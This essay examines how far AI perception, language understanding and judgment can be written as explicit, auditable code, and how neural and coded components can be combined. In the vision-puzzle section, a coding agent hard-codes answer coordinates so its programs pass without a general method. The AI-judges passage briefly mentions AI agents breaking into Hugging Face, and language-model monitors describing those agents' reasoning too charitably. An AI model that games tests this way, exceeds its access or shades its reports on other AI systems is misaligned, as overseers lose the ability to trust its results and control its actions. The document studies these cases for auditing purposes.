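*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) reports an experiment relevant to the tax office's digits. A language model wrote up to 1,000 short functions, each measuring one thing about an image. One function counts the loose ends of pen strokes, because a 5 has loose ends and an 8 has hardly any. A random forest of 500 decision trees then uses the measurements to vote on the digit. Poesia and Sampaio call this combination a LeaPR model, for "learned programmatic representation". The best version read 96.9% of the test digits correctly, against 98.8% for a trained network.

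That looks like a near success until one adds a trivial baseline. The same kind of forest, working directly on the brightness values with no written functions at all, gets 95.6%. Three of the four LeaPR versions did worse than that. Most of the 96.9% therefore requires no written functions, only fitting. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between the trivial method and the network that the written functions close:

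share = (code − trivial) / (network − trivial)

| Task | Forest on raw input | Best LeaPR model | Best network | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.6% | 96.9% | 98.8% | 41% |
| Small grey pictures of clothes | 88.3% | 88.5% | 90.9% | 8% |
| Choosing the same chess move as Stockfish | 14.5% | 33.5% | 58.5% | 43% |

The functions hardly help with clothes, but they help a lot in chess, where people have had names for the useful concepts for centuries. One chess function measures how close each side's pawns are to promotion, with extra weight for pawns that no enemy pawn can stop.

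The chess result also depends on the choice of network. The network in the table was trained on 500 million positions, while the LeaPR model was trained on 200,000. A network of the same design trained on 50 million positions matched Stockfish's move only 30.3% of the time, slightly less often than the LeaPR model. But the LeaPR forests gained almost nothing from more than 200,000 positions, while the network kept improving with more data. A designer who has plenty of data should compare the code with a network trained on all of it.

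The image results probably understate what code can do. GPT-5 mini, a small language model from August 2025, wrote the functions, and it was given only labels such as "digit 5", not the images themselves. A current agent that could look at the misread digits, as Weng's agent looked at its lost games, would have much more information to work with.

Small differences in accuracy matter to the tax office. If the program's errors on each digit are independent, about one five-digit income in seven contains a wrong digit at 96.9% accuracy, compared with one in 17 at 98.8%.

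### Running the program on data unlike the agent's examples

A program can score well on the agent's own examples without a general method. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with a long series of rooms and traps, one of Weng's unattended agents scored 400 points. Its program is basically a list of 86 moves, carried out in order regardless of what is on the screen. This works because the game starts the same way each time and Weng had switched off the option that makes the console randomly repeat moves. Anyone can read the list, but it only reproduces one successful game, and a slightly different start would probably make it fail.

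Agents that can see can also cheat in another way, usually unintentionally. In *Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents wrote programs to solve 500 visual puzzles. Each puzzle had a picture and an instruction, and the program had to draw the solution as a video. The agents scored between 0.89 and 0.92 out of 1. The best video-generating network, which had been trained on the same families of puzzles, scored 0.67.

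In one puzzle, three circles grow from left to right and the solver has to choose the next one. Claude Code's program measures their widths as 21, 39 and 57 pixels, calculates that each is 18 pixels wider than the last, and looks for a candidate that is 75 pixels wide. Codex chose the same circle, but its program contains only the coordinates of the answer. Codex had viewed the picture itself and written down the result, so a neural network did the perception before the program ran.

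To tell these cases apart, Luo and colleagues ran each successful program on another puzzle from the same family. On perception puzzles, 67% of the programs computed their answer from the new picture, but only 27% did so on puzzles that require stored knowledge. Codex had the best score of the three agents, yet only 35% of its programs were general in this sense, compared with 61% for Claude Code. A designer should therefore test every program on new inputs with the agent switched off. The puzzles are also unusually easy to solve with code because they have flat colours and exact shapes. A few lines of code can find an orange circle in such a picture, but finding an orange on a kitchen table in the evening is much harder.

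Shifted data can also reveal that a general method is measuring the wrong thing. Poesia and Sampaio trained a LeaPR model to tell land birds from water birds. It correctly classified every land bird photographed against land, but only 84% of those photographed against water. For one misclassified bird, two of the three most influential functions measured greenery. Other functions described the bird's colours, but the forest made little use of them. Neural networks often make this mistake too, but the written functions' names and descriptions made the cause easy to find.

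Their model for telling AI-written text from human text is even more fragile. It scored 98.8 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, close to the best neural detector's 99.0. But one of its most influential functions computes the share of quotation marks that are curly rather than straight. In that collection, human authors nearly always used one kind throughout, while the AI text often mixed them. A word processor that makes all quotation marks curly might therefore cause the model to misclassify text.

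A good shifted test for the tax office would use forms from a different scanner, year and country, including plenty of barred 7s. The designer should withhold these forms until the agent has finished, because otherwise the agent will write rules for them.

### Checking that a person can still read it

A LeaPR model for chess can contain up to 50,000 lines of written functions. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 250 hours to read them, or about six weeks. That is feasible, but the forest is harder to review. A tree fitted to 60,000 digits usually has thousands of branches, each with its own threshold, so 500 trees probably contain over a million fitted numbers. Poesia and Sampaio used a statistical method to estimate how much each function contributed to a result, which is how they found the greenery. This method helps locate faults, but it doesn't give a complete trace like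 the one for the $2,168 tax bill. The functions meet the definition of explicit code used here, but the model as a whole doesn't.

The number of lines is only a rough guide to how easy code is to maintain. Weng points out that 500 lines with clear modules and good tests may be easy to maintain, while 80 lines that all affect one another may be hopeless. Weng recommends regularly merging an agent's patches into something simpler so that they don't pile up.

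One way to measure readability is to delete a single rule and count how many results change. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026) applies this test to models that answer school science questions. When Claude Opus 5.5 stored its knowledge as a table built from separate written lines, deleting a line changed between 0.5 and 1.8 of 3,530 answers on average. When it wrote the same kind of facts into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, deleting a line changed about 5 answers in one version and 1,350 in another. For a stricter test, a reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's comments could first predict which results will change. If the predictions are mostly wrong, the program isn't auditable in practice, even if it looks tidy.

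### What happens when a language model writes the weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small neural network directly instead of training it. Its network for a miniature version of Breakout had 20,486 weights and scored 517. The researchers compared this with a score of 25 for a network trained with PPO. That was a weak baseline, because another team had reached 679 with carefully tuned PPO, although its scoring may have differed. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the MIT experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) and got scores of 514, 550 and 307.

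The written network could be expressed as an ordinary program. Two language models independently translated it into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested. The same strategy is also harder to write as weights than as code. Claude Opus 5's Python program for the game scored 580, while the network it wrote scored about 31.

Handwritten digits were much harder. Astra's networks classified 49.6% of them correctly on average. A simple template method, which compares each image with the average image of each digit, got 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size got 96.7%. Astra's networks recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s.

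This experiment was much stricter than a test of code. Astra had to answer in a single reply, with no tools or images, so it couldn't run its network, look at a misread 9 or collect statistics. It also had to turn every idea about a digit's shape into weights. The 50% is better seen as a floor for what a model can do from general knowledge of digits. It is still far better than blind search. In Pike's contribution to *Late-Breaking Abstracts* (2025), programs evolved by random mutation and selection reached about 50% on only four digits, where guessing gets 25%, and the best program got 65%.

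Ok and Lee tried the same with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. Networks written by Claude Opus 5.5 got 21% to 28% right, compared with 49% to 71% for the same designs after training and 10% for guessing. The conditions were less strict than for the digits, because the model could run code in a sandbox. In one version it also saw 192 pictures from each category, which made almost no difference. However, it wasn't allowed to process the pictures with code, so it couldn't measure, look at its failures and try again, which is what made Weng's agent successful. The result suggests that recognising everyday photographs would be hard to code, but it isn't a proper test of that.

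### What separates the successes from the failures

The successful programs work with a state made up of named variables. In Breakout, these are the position and speed of the ball and the position of the paddle. In Ant, they are joint angles and foot contacts, which the simulator supplies. In the circle puzzle, they are three widths. Once a program has these values, its rules can be short. Finding the values on a screen is also easy if objects always have the same colour, as the ball does in Breakout.

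Photographs lack such a state, and Ok and Lee have the clearest evidence that this matters. In another version of their CIFAR-10 experiment, a network called DINOv2 first sorted small patches of the photographs into 256 groups of similar patches. The language model looked at five pictures for each group, named the object in each, and wrote a table linking groups to categories. This table classified 96.1% of the test photographs correctly, compared with at most 28% when the model worked from raw pixels. Ok and Lee's explanation is that a weight on a single pixel has no meaning that anyone can name. Most of the accuracy comes from DINOv2, since ordinary training on its groups reaches 95.8% with only 100 labelled pictures. But the experiment shows that the difficult step was getting from pixels to nameable parts, which took a network, while a readable table could do the rest.

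The flower recogniser by Segerie and Gédéon used neural networks to detect named parts of a flower. It looked for petals and a central disk, which together make a flower head, and for a leaf and a stem. Naming the parts made faults easy to locate. On one photograph, for example, they could see that the petal detector was right and the disk detector was wrong. They could also replace the petal detector without a noticeable loss of accuracy. But they had to sort the training images by hand because the language models of 2024 were too unreliable. The recogniser was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing gets 50%, while a single network with about 1,000 weights got 92%. So using named parts reduced accuracy, at least in this early prototype. The result is only weak evidence about pure code, because the recogniser still relied on networks.

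All the successes also had feedback that showed which rule failed. Qiu and colleagues use the game Snake to explain why a score isn't enough. If the snake hits a wall, the program may have misjudged where the head was, followed a bad rule for turning, or turned too late. Each fault needs a different repair, and an agent that picks the wrong one wastes one of its few attempts. A log of where the program located the head at each step would distinguish these faults. Weng's agent had such records for Breakout. In Montezuma's Revenge, an earlier search got much closer to the first key but its score stayed at zero, so the score didn't show which moves were worth keeping.

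Coding agents have done worse at controlling simulated robots without this kind of feedback. Weng's agent, which could run its programs, wrote readable rules for the running robot HalfCheetah and added planning with a simulator. It scored in the range of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, but on one set of tasks gave it only recordings of earlier runs. The agent could check whether its program chose the same actions as the recorded controller, but not what would happen when the program chose differently. It averaged 59.9 on running and hopping robots, against 80.6 for the best learning method. On tasks for a robotic hand it averaged 17.4, while a network trained to imitate the recordings scored 34.8. Some of this gap may come from the tasks themselves, since nobody has good names for the small adjustments a hand makes as it turns a pen.

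Reading digits in boxes on a tax form looks like a promising task to code. Strokes, loops and loose ends have names, and code can find them in a clean scan. If the program misreads a 9, the agent can look at the image and see that a small gap in the loop made the program count an extra loose end. Counting palm trees in holiday photographs is harder to code. The parts have names, such as "trunk" and "frond", but nobody knows how to find them reliably without a neural network. When the count is wrong, there may be no single rule that caused the error.

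Weng sees about the same limit, and cannot imagine an agent writing pure Python code that solves ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. For robots, Weng suggests using small, specialised networks to recognise objects and estimate their state, and written rules for safety limits, testing and recovery from local failures.

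## Testing whether language understanding and judgment can be coded

Text reaches a computer as characters and words, so a language program doesn't have to find the parts it names among millions of pixel values. Language therefore seems better suited than vision to explicit code, and people were trying to code it by hand decades before coding agents existed.

### Forty years of writing down common sense

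The largest attempt is Cyc, which the AI researcher Doug Lenat started in 1984. Lenat told WIRED (*CYC-O*, 1994) that around 1983 nearly every branch of AI had been held back because its programs had no common sense. He set out to write down what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it. Examples in Lenat (1995) include that people must be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. He expected that a program with enough of this knowledge would learn the rest by reading.

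*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that the staff found the rules by taking ordinary sentences and looking for what the writer had assumed. In a sentence about leading a horse into a barn, "its head" means the horse's head, but "its roof" means the barn's roof. So a staff member would write that horses have heads, generalise this to animals, and add that anything with a head has only one. Each rule holds by default, which leaves room for exceptions such as the three-headed Cerberus. General rules also saved work, since one rule about the biological family tree replaced around a hundred million separate statements such as "no moose is a mouse".

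In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that effort. According to *CYC*, by 1995 the system had taken about 100 person-years and held about a million handwritten axioms. By 2017 it held about 24.5 million, after some 2,000 person-years, or roughly ten minutes per axiom. Lenat's estimate of the effort was about right, but Cyc had about 100 times his minimum number of rules and still couldn't learn by reading.

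Cyc could reason, though. If told that a person sees their daughter take her first step, it can conclude that the person is smiling, because people love their children, a first step is an achievement, and we are happy when people we love achieve something. It prints each step and the origin of every rule it used, which is the kind of trace an auditor wants. It has more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules to help it answer quickly, and its arguments are often a hundred steps long. But a valid argument from rules that are usually true can still reach a false conclusion. If an argument used a hundred independent rules, each true 99% of the time, all of them would hold only 37% of the time.

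MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use, including answering queries about patients at the Cleveland Clinic. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it a "catastrophic failure" because it needed endless input and couldn't improve by itself. Cyc's defenders think the goal was right. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, argues that somebody still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a magnificent experiment but says it showed the need for more than logic.

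*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) offers another explanation, that Cyc may have had little influence because it was a closed system. That could explain why few outsiders built on it, but not why its own staff, who had full access, never got it to learn by reading. Lenat and Marcus concede that understanding language remained unsolved. Cyc could turn its logic into stilted English, but turning English into logic was much harder. They proposed pairing Cyc with a language model, which would make it a hybrid system.

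### Rules that need constant repair

Other companies coded only one specialist's job rather than common sense. Their programs, called expert systems, applied if-then rules that engineers collected by interviewing specialists. One of the best documented is XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used to check that the parts in a customer's order would work together. It had roughly 750 rules when it went into use in 1980. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) later counted 6,200, about half of which changed every year, or around 12 per working day. XCON still performed well, but they reported that it was getting harder to change.

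Cyc had a similar problem with labour. When its managers tried larger teams, total output usually fell because the work became less coherent. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) concludes that the main problem with rules is the work of writing and maintaining them, not their accuracy. If that is right, coding agents should make rules practical again.

### What coding agents do with text

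*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) uses a system called CLIPPER to test whether language understanding and judgment can be coded. CLIPPER gives a language model up to 100 labelled examples and prompts it to write one rule as a short Python function. It then scores the rule on all the training examples, gives more weight to those that the rules so far get wrong, and prompts the model for another rule. The finished program runs without a language model.

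Each rule gets a vote whose size depends on its record. If p is the total weight of the spam messages a rule matches and q is the weight of the ordinary messages it matches by mistake, then, leaving out a small correction,

vote = ½ ln(p/q)

A rule with p = 0.20 and q = 0.02 gets a vote of about 1.15. CLIPPER then cuts the weight of the spam that the rule caught to about a third and roughly triples the weight of its mistakes, so the next rule has to handle what this one missed. To classify a message, the program adds the votes of the rules that match it to a default vote for "not spam". The votes are fitted numbers, but there are few, and a reader can predict what changing one would do.

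On tasks that use tables of data, such as predicting income or loan repayment, CLIPPER was about as good as the best older methods. It used a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the version and the amount of data. Some of its accuracy came from using the meanings of the columns. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names with meaningless labels, the average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

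The gain over older methods was much larger on text. With 750 training examples, CLIPPER's average error on five tasks was 14.8%, against 21.3% for the best older method. Its error varied widely between tasks. CLIPPER misclassified only 2.0% of text messages when detecting spam, but it misclassified 19% to 25% of product, restaurant and film reviews, where guessing would get 50% wrong. Spam tends to contain telltale words and links, while a reviewer can praise a film in words that usually signal complaint.

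The same divide appears within one set of medical notes. CLIPPER's rules were good at extracting stated values such as age, weight and sodium level, with an F1 of 93.7. Rules that the researchers wrote with Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, scored 95.3. Many of these rules are regular expressions, or text search patterns, such as one that finds a number followed by "-year-old". But CLIPPER was right at most 28.5% of the time when it had to decide which of 55 medical calculators to use for a note, which requires working out what the note is about.

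How far are rules behind language models? Three comparisons give an idea.

| Task | Readable method | Accuracy | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bank customers' questions into five types | CLIPPER, at most 30 rules | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| Sorting news stories into four topics | Weighted word counts | 80.0% | 89.7% |
| Sorting documents by the kind of sensitive content | 48 regular expressions | 52.7% | 95.0% |

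The 98.0% for bank questions comes from Kovács and colleagues, who used a different language model from the one that wrote CLIPPER's rules. Their own system wrote 126 rules but reached an F1 of only 75.1, so how an agent writes rules matters a great deal. The news figures come from *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026). The third row overstates the gap, because *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) didn't optimise its regular expressions. The expressions still found 84% of documents with passwords and keys, which have fixed formats, but none of the medical or confidential ones.

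Language models can also help repair rules, within limits. Kovács and colleagues used rules to find personal information in court decisions, and one rule wrongly labelled case numbers such as 1432/03 as quantities. They explained the mistake in a sentence, along with two other corrections, and a language model revised the rules in 92 seconds. The F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. However, the score for nationalities, professions and similar details fell from 40.4 to 37.7, although none of the corrections concerned them. The drop may be noise, since repeated runs vary by about three points, but it could also be a side effect of the revision, a problem XCON's engineers would have recognised.

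### Law that translates and law that doesn't

Law is a good test of whether judgment can be coded, because legislators have already tried to write the rules down and courts have recorded where they fell short. Some rules translate completely. A single person under 65 generally had to file a US tax return for 2024 if their gross income was at least $14,600:

```
def must_file(gross_income):
    return gross_income >= 14600
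```

Each exception, such as one for the self-employed, would take a few more lines. Nothing is left to interpret once someone supplies the income.

But a rule with numbers in it can still be incomplete. Shay and colleagues (2013) gave 52 programmers the speed limits and the recorded speeds from an hour-long commute, and asked each to write a program that issues speeding tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide how much leeway to allow and whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or many. A legislature could easily fill this gap by settling both points in a sentence.

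The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a harder example in 1958. A rule that forbids vehicles in a public park clearly bans cars, but it may or may not ban bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled cases and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable ones. A programmer could list bicycles and skates, but would have to update the list when electric scooters appeared.

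Lon Fuller replied the same year with a harder case for a programmer, in which local patriots want to mount a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A program can flag a scooter as unclear, but the truck fits any definition of a vehicle, so the program would ban it without flagging it. It could catch the problem only if it took account of the rule's purpose.

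"Reasonable care", the standard for negligence, even has a formula. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore, Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss:

```
def negligent(burden, probability, loss):
    return burden < probability * loss
```

The code is correct but nearly useless, because all the judgment goes into determining its three inputs, and nobody had those numbers. Hand instead decided by considering the short January days and the wartime activity in the harbour.

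Language models can now do much of the translating. Janatian and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn legislation into decision paths for a legal help tool, and in a blind comparison reviewers rated 60% of them equal to or better than paths written by people. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used language models to put a taxpayer's situation into logical form, and a separate program to compute the tax. This method worked much better when the tax law was already in logical form and the model was given similar cases that someone had translated correctly. Current models are far stronger and probably make fewer mistakes. But even a better model can't find a definition of "vehicle" that the legislature never chose, and if it supplies its own without flagging it, it is making law instead of translating it.

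### Situations the programmers didn't foresee

The former robotics developer who posed the palm-tree challenge accepts that an enormous number of superintelligent programmers might hand-code a chatbot full of world knowledge. The developer argues that the chatbot would be helpless against anyone who invents a situation its programmers didn't foresee. It would have to recognise that someone is fooling it in a new way, which takes a broad picture of the world that extends to unfamiliar cases. The developer expects any such picture to be another giant array of numbers.

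Tax law offers some support for this. Advisers design transactions that obey every rule but defeat the rules' purpose. In 2010, after decades of dealing with such transactions, Congress added a vague standard to its precise rules by writing an old court doctrine into the tax code. Where it applies, a transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way", apart from its effect on tax, and have a substantial purpose besides saving tax. Readable rules may even help an adversary, since a spammer who can read a filter's rules can see which words to misspell.

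The usual reply is that neural networks also fail outside their training data. The language model that scored 95.0% on sensitive documents got 82% right on medical transcripts from a source that its developers had kept out of training. Butler and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 50.7% of credit reports, about the same as guessing, because it labelled most borrowers as risky. CLIPPER's rules were right about 70% of the time on a version of the same data. Neural judges can also be biased. Kumar and colleagues point out that investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents used simple regular expressions to sort the agents' messages. Language models had tended to describe the agents' reasoning too charitably.

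This reply shows that neural networks can fail on unexpected inputs, but it doesn't show that rules handle such inputs equally well. The language model made 18 mistakes on the unfamiliar medical transcripts, but each time it classified the document as personal information, a neighbouring category, and so still treated it as sensitive. The regular expressions had recognised no medical documents.

One advantage of rules is that the program can leave a question unanswered. The 126 rules for bank questions matched only 62.5% of the questions but were right on 97.6% of those, and the system could pass the rest to a person. This works well for new situations that match no rule, but it doesn't help with Fuller's truck or with a tax shelter built to match a rule exactly. The adversary argument is therefore strongest when someone gains from fooling the program and nobody reviews its confident answers.

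### Splitting a judgment

Most judgments contain some steps that code can handle. A workable rule is to code every step that combines named facts, but to code how a fact is determined only if informed people, judging the same cases separately, nearly always agree on it. The code should take every other fact as a named input, with a short list of allowed answers that includes "unclear".

A home seller might live in a flat on weekdays and in a house at weekends. The home-sale exemption requires two years of use, which US tax regulations define as 24 full months or 730 days, so code can do the adding up. If someone alternates between two homes, the regulations ordinarily treat the one they use for most of the year as the principal residence. Code can count nights too, and at five nights a week the flat would be the principal residence by default.

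The word "ordinarily" can't be translated into code. The regulations list other things to consider, such as where the owner works, where the family lives and which address is on the tax return, but give no weights. The only question left is whether anything outweighs the count of nights. The code can prompt a person to answer it and record who answered and on what grounds.

The designer should then test the split on past cases. Two reviewers could answer the question separately for 100 sellers, including some who arranged their affairs to qualify. If the reviewers agree on nearly all of them, an agent can try to code more of the answer. If they often disagree, more code will only hide the disagreement. The designer should also count how many sellers the question arises for. If it arises only for those with two homes, clerks can probably answer it. If it arises for most sellers, the tax office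 will want a language model to answer it, and somebody has to decide what that model may pass to the code.

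## Choosing where the neural component sits and what it may output

Suppose the tax office wants a language model to judge which of a seller's two homes is the principal residence. The office still has to design the interface, meaning the point where the model passes its output to explicit code and the set of values it may pass. The model could return one of four labels, write a page of reasoning, or handle the whole case and use the tax rule as a tool. Even with the same model, this choice heavily affects how much an auditor can establish.

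Most hybrid systems use one of four arrangements, and large ones often combine several.

### A network supplies symbols and code applies the rules

A symbol is a named value, such as "pedestrian" or the digit 4, that explicit code uses and a neural component may supply. The tax office's form reader works like this:

```
digits = [read_digit(box) for box in income_boxes]   # network
income = to_number(digits)                           # code
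bill = tax(income)                                   # code
```

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used the same layout to grade arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale. A network first described each x-ray with ten values that radiologists use, such as joint space narrowing, and the grade depended only on those values. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct that value and get a new grade. The grades were about as accurate as those of an ordinary network.

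However, the second half of this system, which turned the ten values into a grade, was another small network rather than explicit code. A related system, which identified 200 species of birds from 112 yes-or-no attributes, used about 22,400 fitted weights for the equivalent step. A designer who wants a full audit would have to write rules for this step instead. That seems feasible for the x-rays, because radiologists already grade them from these ten values, but much harder for the birds.

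*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* points out that even a faithful trace of the rules doesn't explain how the network produced the symbols (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026).

### Code runs the procedure and calls a model for single steps

*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an early example, prompted a language model to answer each question by writing a program, even if parts of it couldn't run. To count the fruits in a list, the program might call an undefined function, `is_fruit("orange")`. Python ran every line it could, and the language model supplied the results of the others. This method scored 84% on a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, 12 percentage points more than the same model scored by reasoning in words.

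Chain of Code is less auditable than it looks. The model writes a new program for every question, so an auditor has no fixed code to read in advance. When a line fails to run, the model also generates the program's whole next state, so a call that should only answer "is this a fruit?" could change any variable.

Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, fixed both problems for office tasks that people repeat. They recorded a general AI agent doing a task once, converted the recording into a program, and had language models find and repair its faults. One task was to make every slide in a presentation blue. The first program pressed Ctrl+A to select all the slides, but only one turned blue. The repaired program edits the file directly and then reloads it, roughly like this:

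```
run_script(make_every_slide_blue)              # code
click("File menu")                             # model finds the menu
if state_satisfies("menu shows Reload"):       # model answers yes or no
    click("Reload")                            # model finds the item
```

In these programs, the model can return only a screen position or a yes-or-no answer, and the order of the steps is fixed. Suh and colleagues compared the programs with the general agent, which replans every step on every run.

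| Tasks and model | Agent: average success | Agent: success in all three runs | Program: average success | Program: success in all three runs | Agent's cost per run compared with the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific software, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 26.0% | 15 times |
| Scientific software, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 29.6% | 48.7% | 42.6% | 65 times |
| Office and desktop, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 34.6% | 53.6% | 50.4% | 67 times |
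| Office and desktop, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 68.4% | 72.9% | 72.0% | 217 times |

The programs cost a few dollars each to build, and the savings covered this after 3 to 27 runs. Their main advantage, though, is that they nearly always give the same result twice. A consistent program can still be wrong. With Claude Opus 5 on the office tasks, unrepaired programs made straight from recordings were almost as consistent but succeeded in all three runs on only 45.2% of tasks.

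### A network proposes and code checks

Here the network may use any method it likes, because nothing leaves the system until explicit code has accepted it:

```
for attempt in range(100):
    answer = propose(problem)          # network
    if check(problem, answer):         # code
        return answer
return "no answer found"
```

This works well when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try the primes in order, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication.

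A neural component's output can take far less time to check than to produce. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one independent checking program accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in about three. The checkers are small enough for people to examine, so trusting the proof doesn't require auditing Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

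People still had to check the specification, because if Alpöge and Claude had written down the wrong statement, the checkers would have accepted a valid proof of something else. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already published a formal statement of the hypothesis as part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and the library certified "both the statement and the proof". A proof can pass these checks before anyone understands it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understands this one yet.

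A checker can't help where nobody can write a specification, as with counting palm trees, but even a partial specification can catch many errors. If a tax form lists wages of $18,500, interest of $1,500 and a total income of $20,000, a line of code can test whether the numbers add up. If the network misreads the total as $26,000, the test fails and the form goes to a clerk. The test would miss two errors that cancel out. Marra and colleagues describe a similar case in protein design, where a network can have trouble meeting several exact requirements at once, such as a certain charge and certain amino-acid counts. A constraint solver can enforce these requirements, but it can't determine whether the protein will function as intended.

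### How a shield checks actions

A system that acts in the world needs a checker that looks ahead, because it's too late to reject an action once it has caused harm. A shield is a program that blocks an action if it could lead to a violation of the specification later, even if the action is harmless now. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank. A network learns when to open the inlet valve so that the heater uses little energy. This part has no written rule because nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level. The safety requirements are written as explicit rules. The tank must never run dry or reach 100 litres, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds.

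The designer also has to describe how the tank can behave. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. A program then treats control of the valve as a game in which the flows are always the worst possible within these ranges. It first marks every state where the tank has overflowed or run dry. It then marks every state from which the tank could enter a marked state whatever the valve does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The shield allows any action that is certain to avoid the marked states.

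For example, the shield won't let the valve open above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could take the tank from 94 litres to 100.

A shield can sit in front of the network and give it a list of safe actions, or sit behind it and replace unsafe ones. Either way, the network can still take any safe action. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the controller as a black box, so a designer can retrain the network without rebuilding the shield. The alternative is to penalise unsafe actions during training, but Marra and colleagues warn that a network can trade a penalty off against other rewards, so this encourages safe behaviour without enforcing it. The shield's guarantee holds only if the sensors and the description of the tank are accurate.

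### A model chooses the steps and code supplies tools

In the last arrangement, the only fixed part is a loop:

```
while not finished:
    step = model(goal, history)        # network
    result = run_tool(step)            # code
    history.append((step, result))
```

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code work this way. After Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the program succeeds because it combines classical code with a neural network, pointing to a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points. The program is certainly a hybrid, but an auditor could read all 486 branches and still not know which files the agent will edit, because the model's output determines that.

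The general agent that Suh and colleagues used as a baseline also belongs here. Giving such an agent a library of reusable routines didn't make it more consistent. With Claude Opus 5 on the office tasks, the agent with the library had an average success rate of 73.8%, but it succeeded in all three runs on 67.6% of the tasks.

The advantage of this arrangement is flexibility. Suh and colleagues also tried tasks that take a skilled person more than an hour on average. The agent fully completed 22.4% of them in all three runs, while the programs completed 16.8%. The programs averaged 970 lines, and converting such long recordings introduced mistakes.

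The five audit operations reach different parts of each arrangement.

| | Network supplies symbols | Code calls a model | Network proposes, code checks | Model chooses the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | From the symbols to the result | Every step, but not the inside of a call | Why an answer passed, not where it came from | The list of steps, not the reasons for them |
| Predict | The result for any given symbols | The possible sequences of steps | That any accepted answer will meet the specification | Very little |
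| Locate faults | A wrong symbol or a wrong rule | The faulty line or call, if the log is complete | A bad specification or a bug in the checker | Often the first bad step, but not its cause |
| Edit | The rules | Any coded step | The specification | The tools and their limits |
| Prove | Properties of the rules | Properties that hold whatever the model returns | That accepted answers meet the specification | Only limits that the tools enforce |

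A designer should use a checker wherever a specification exists, and can add one to any of the other arrangements. If there is no specification but someone can write down the steps, code should run the procedure. Letting a model choose the steps makes sense only if they vary too much to write down, and the model's tools should then be unable to do serious harm.

### How much an interface can carry

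The width of an interface is the most information that one output can carry, in bits:

width = log₂(number of allowed outputs)

If the model that classifies the seller's homes may output only "flat", "house", "neither" or "unclear", its output is 2 bits wide. A five-digit income takes about 17 bits, and the 112 bird attributes take 112 bits. A text of 500 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry up to about 8,300 bits. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, but code that accepts free text must handle any of them.

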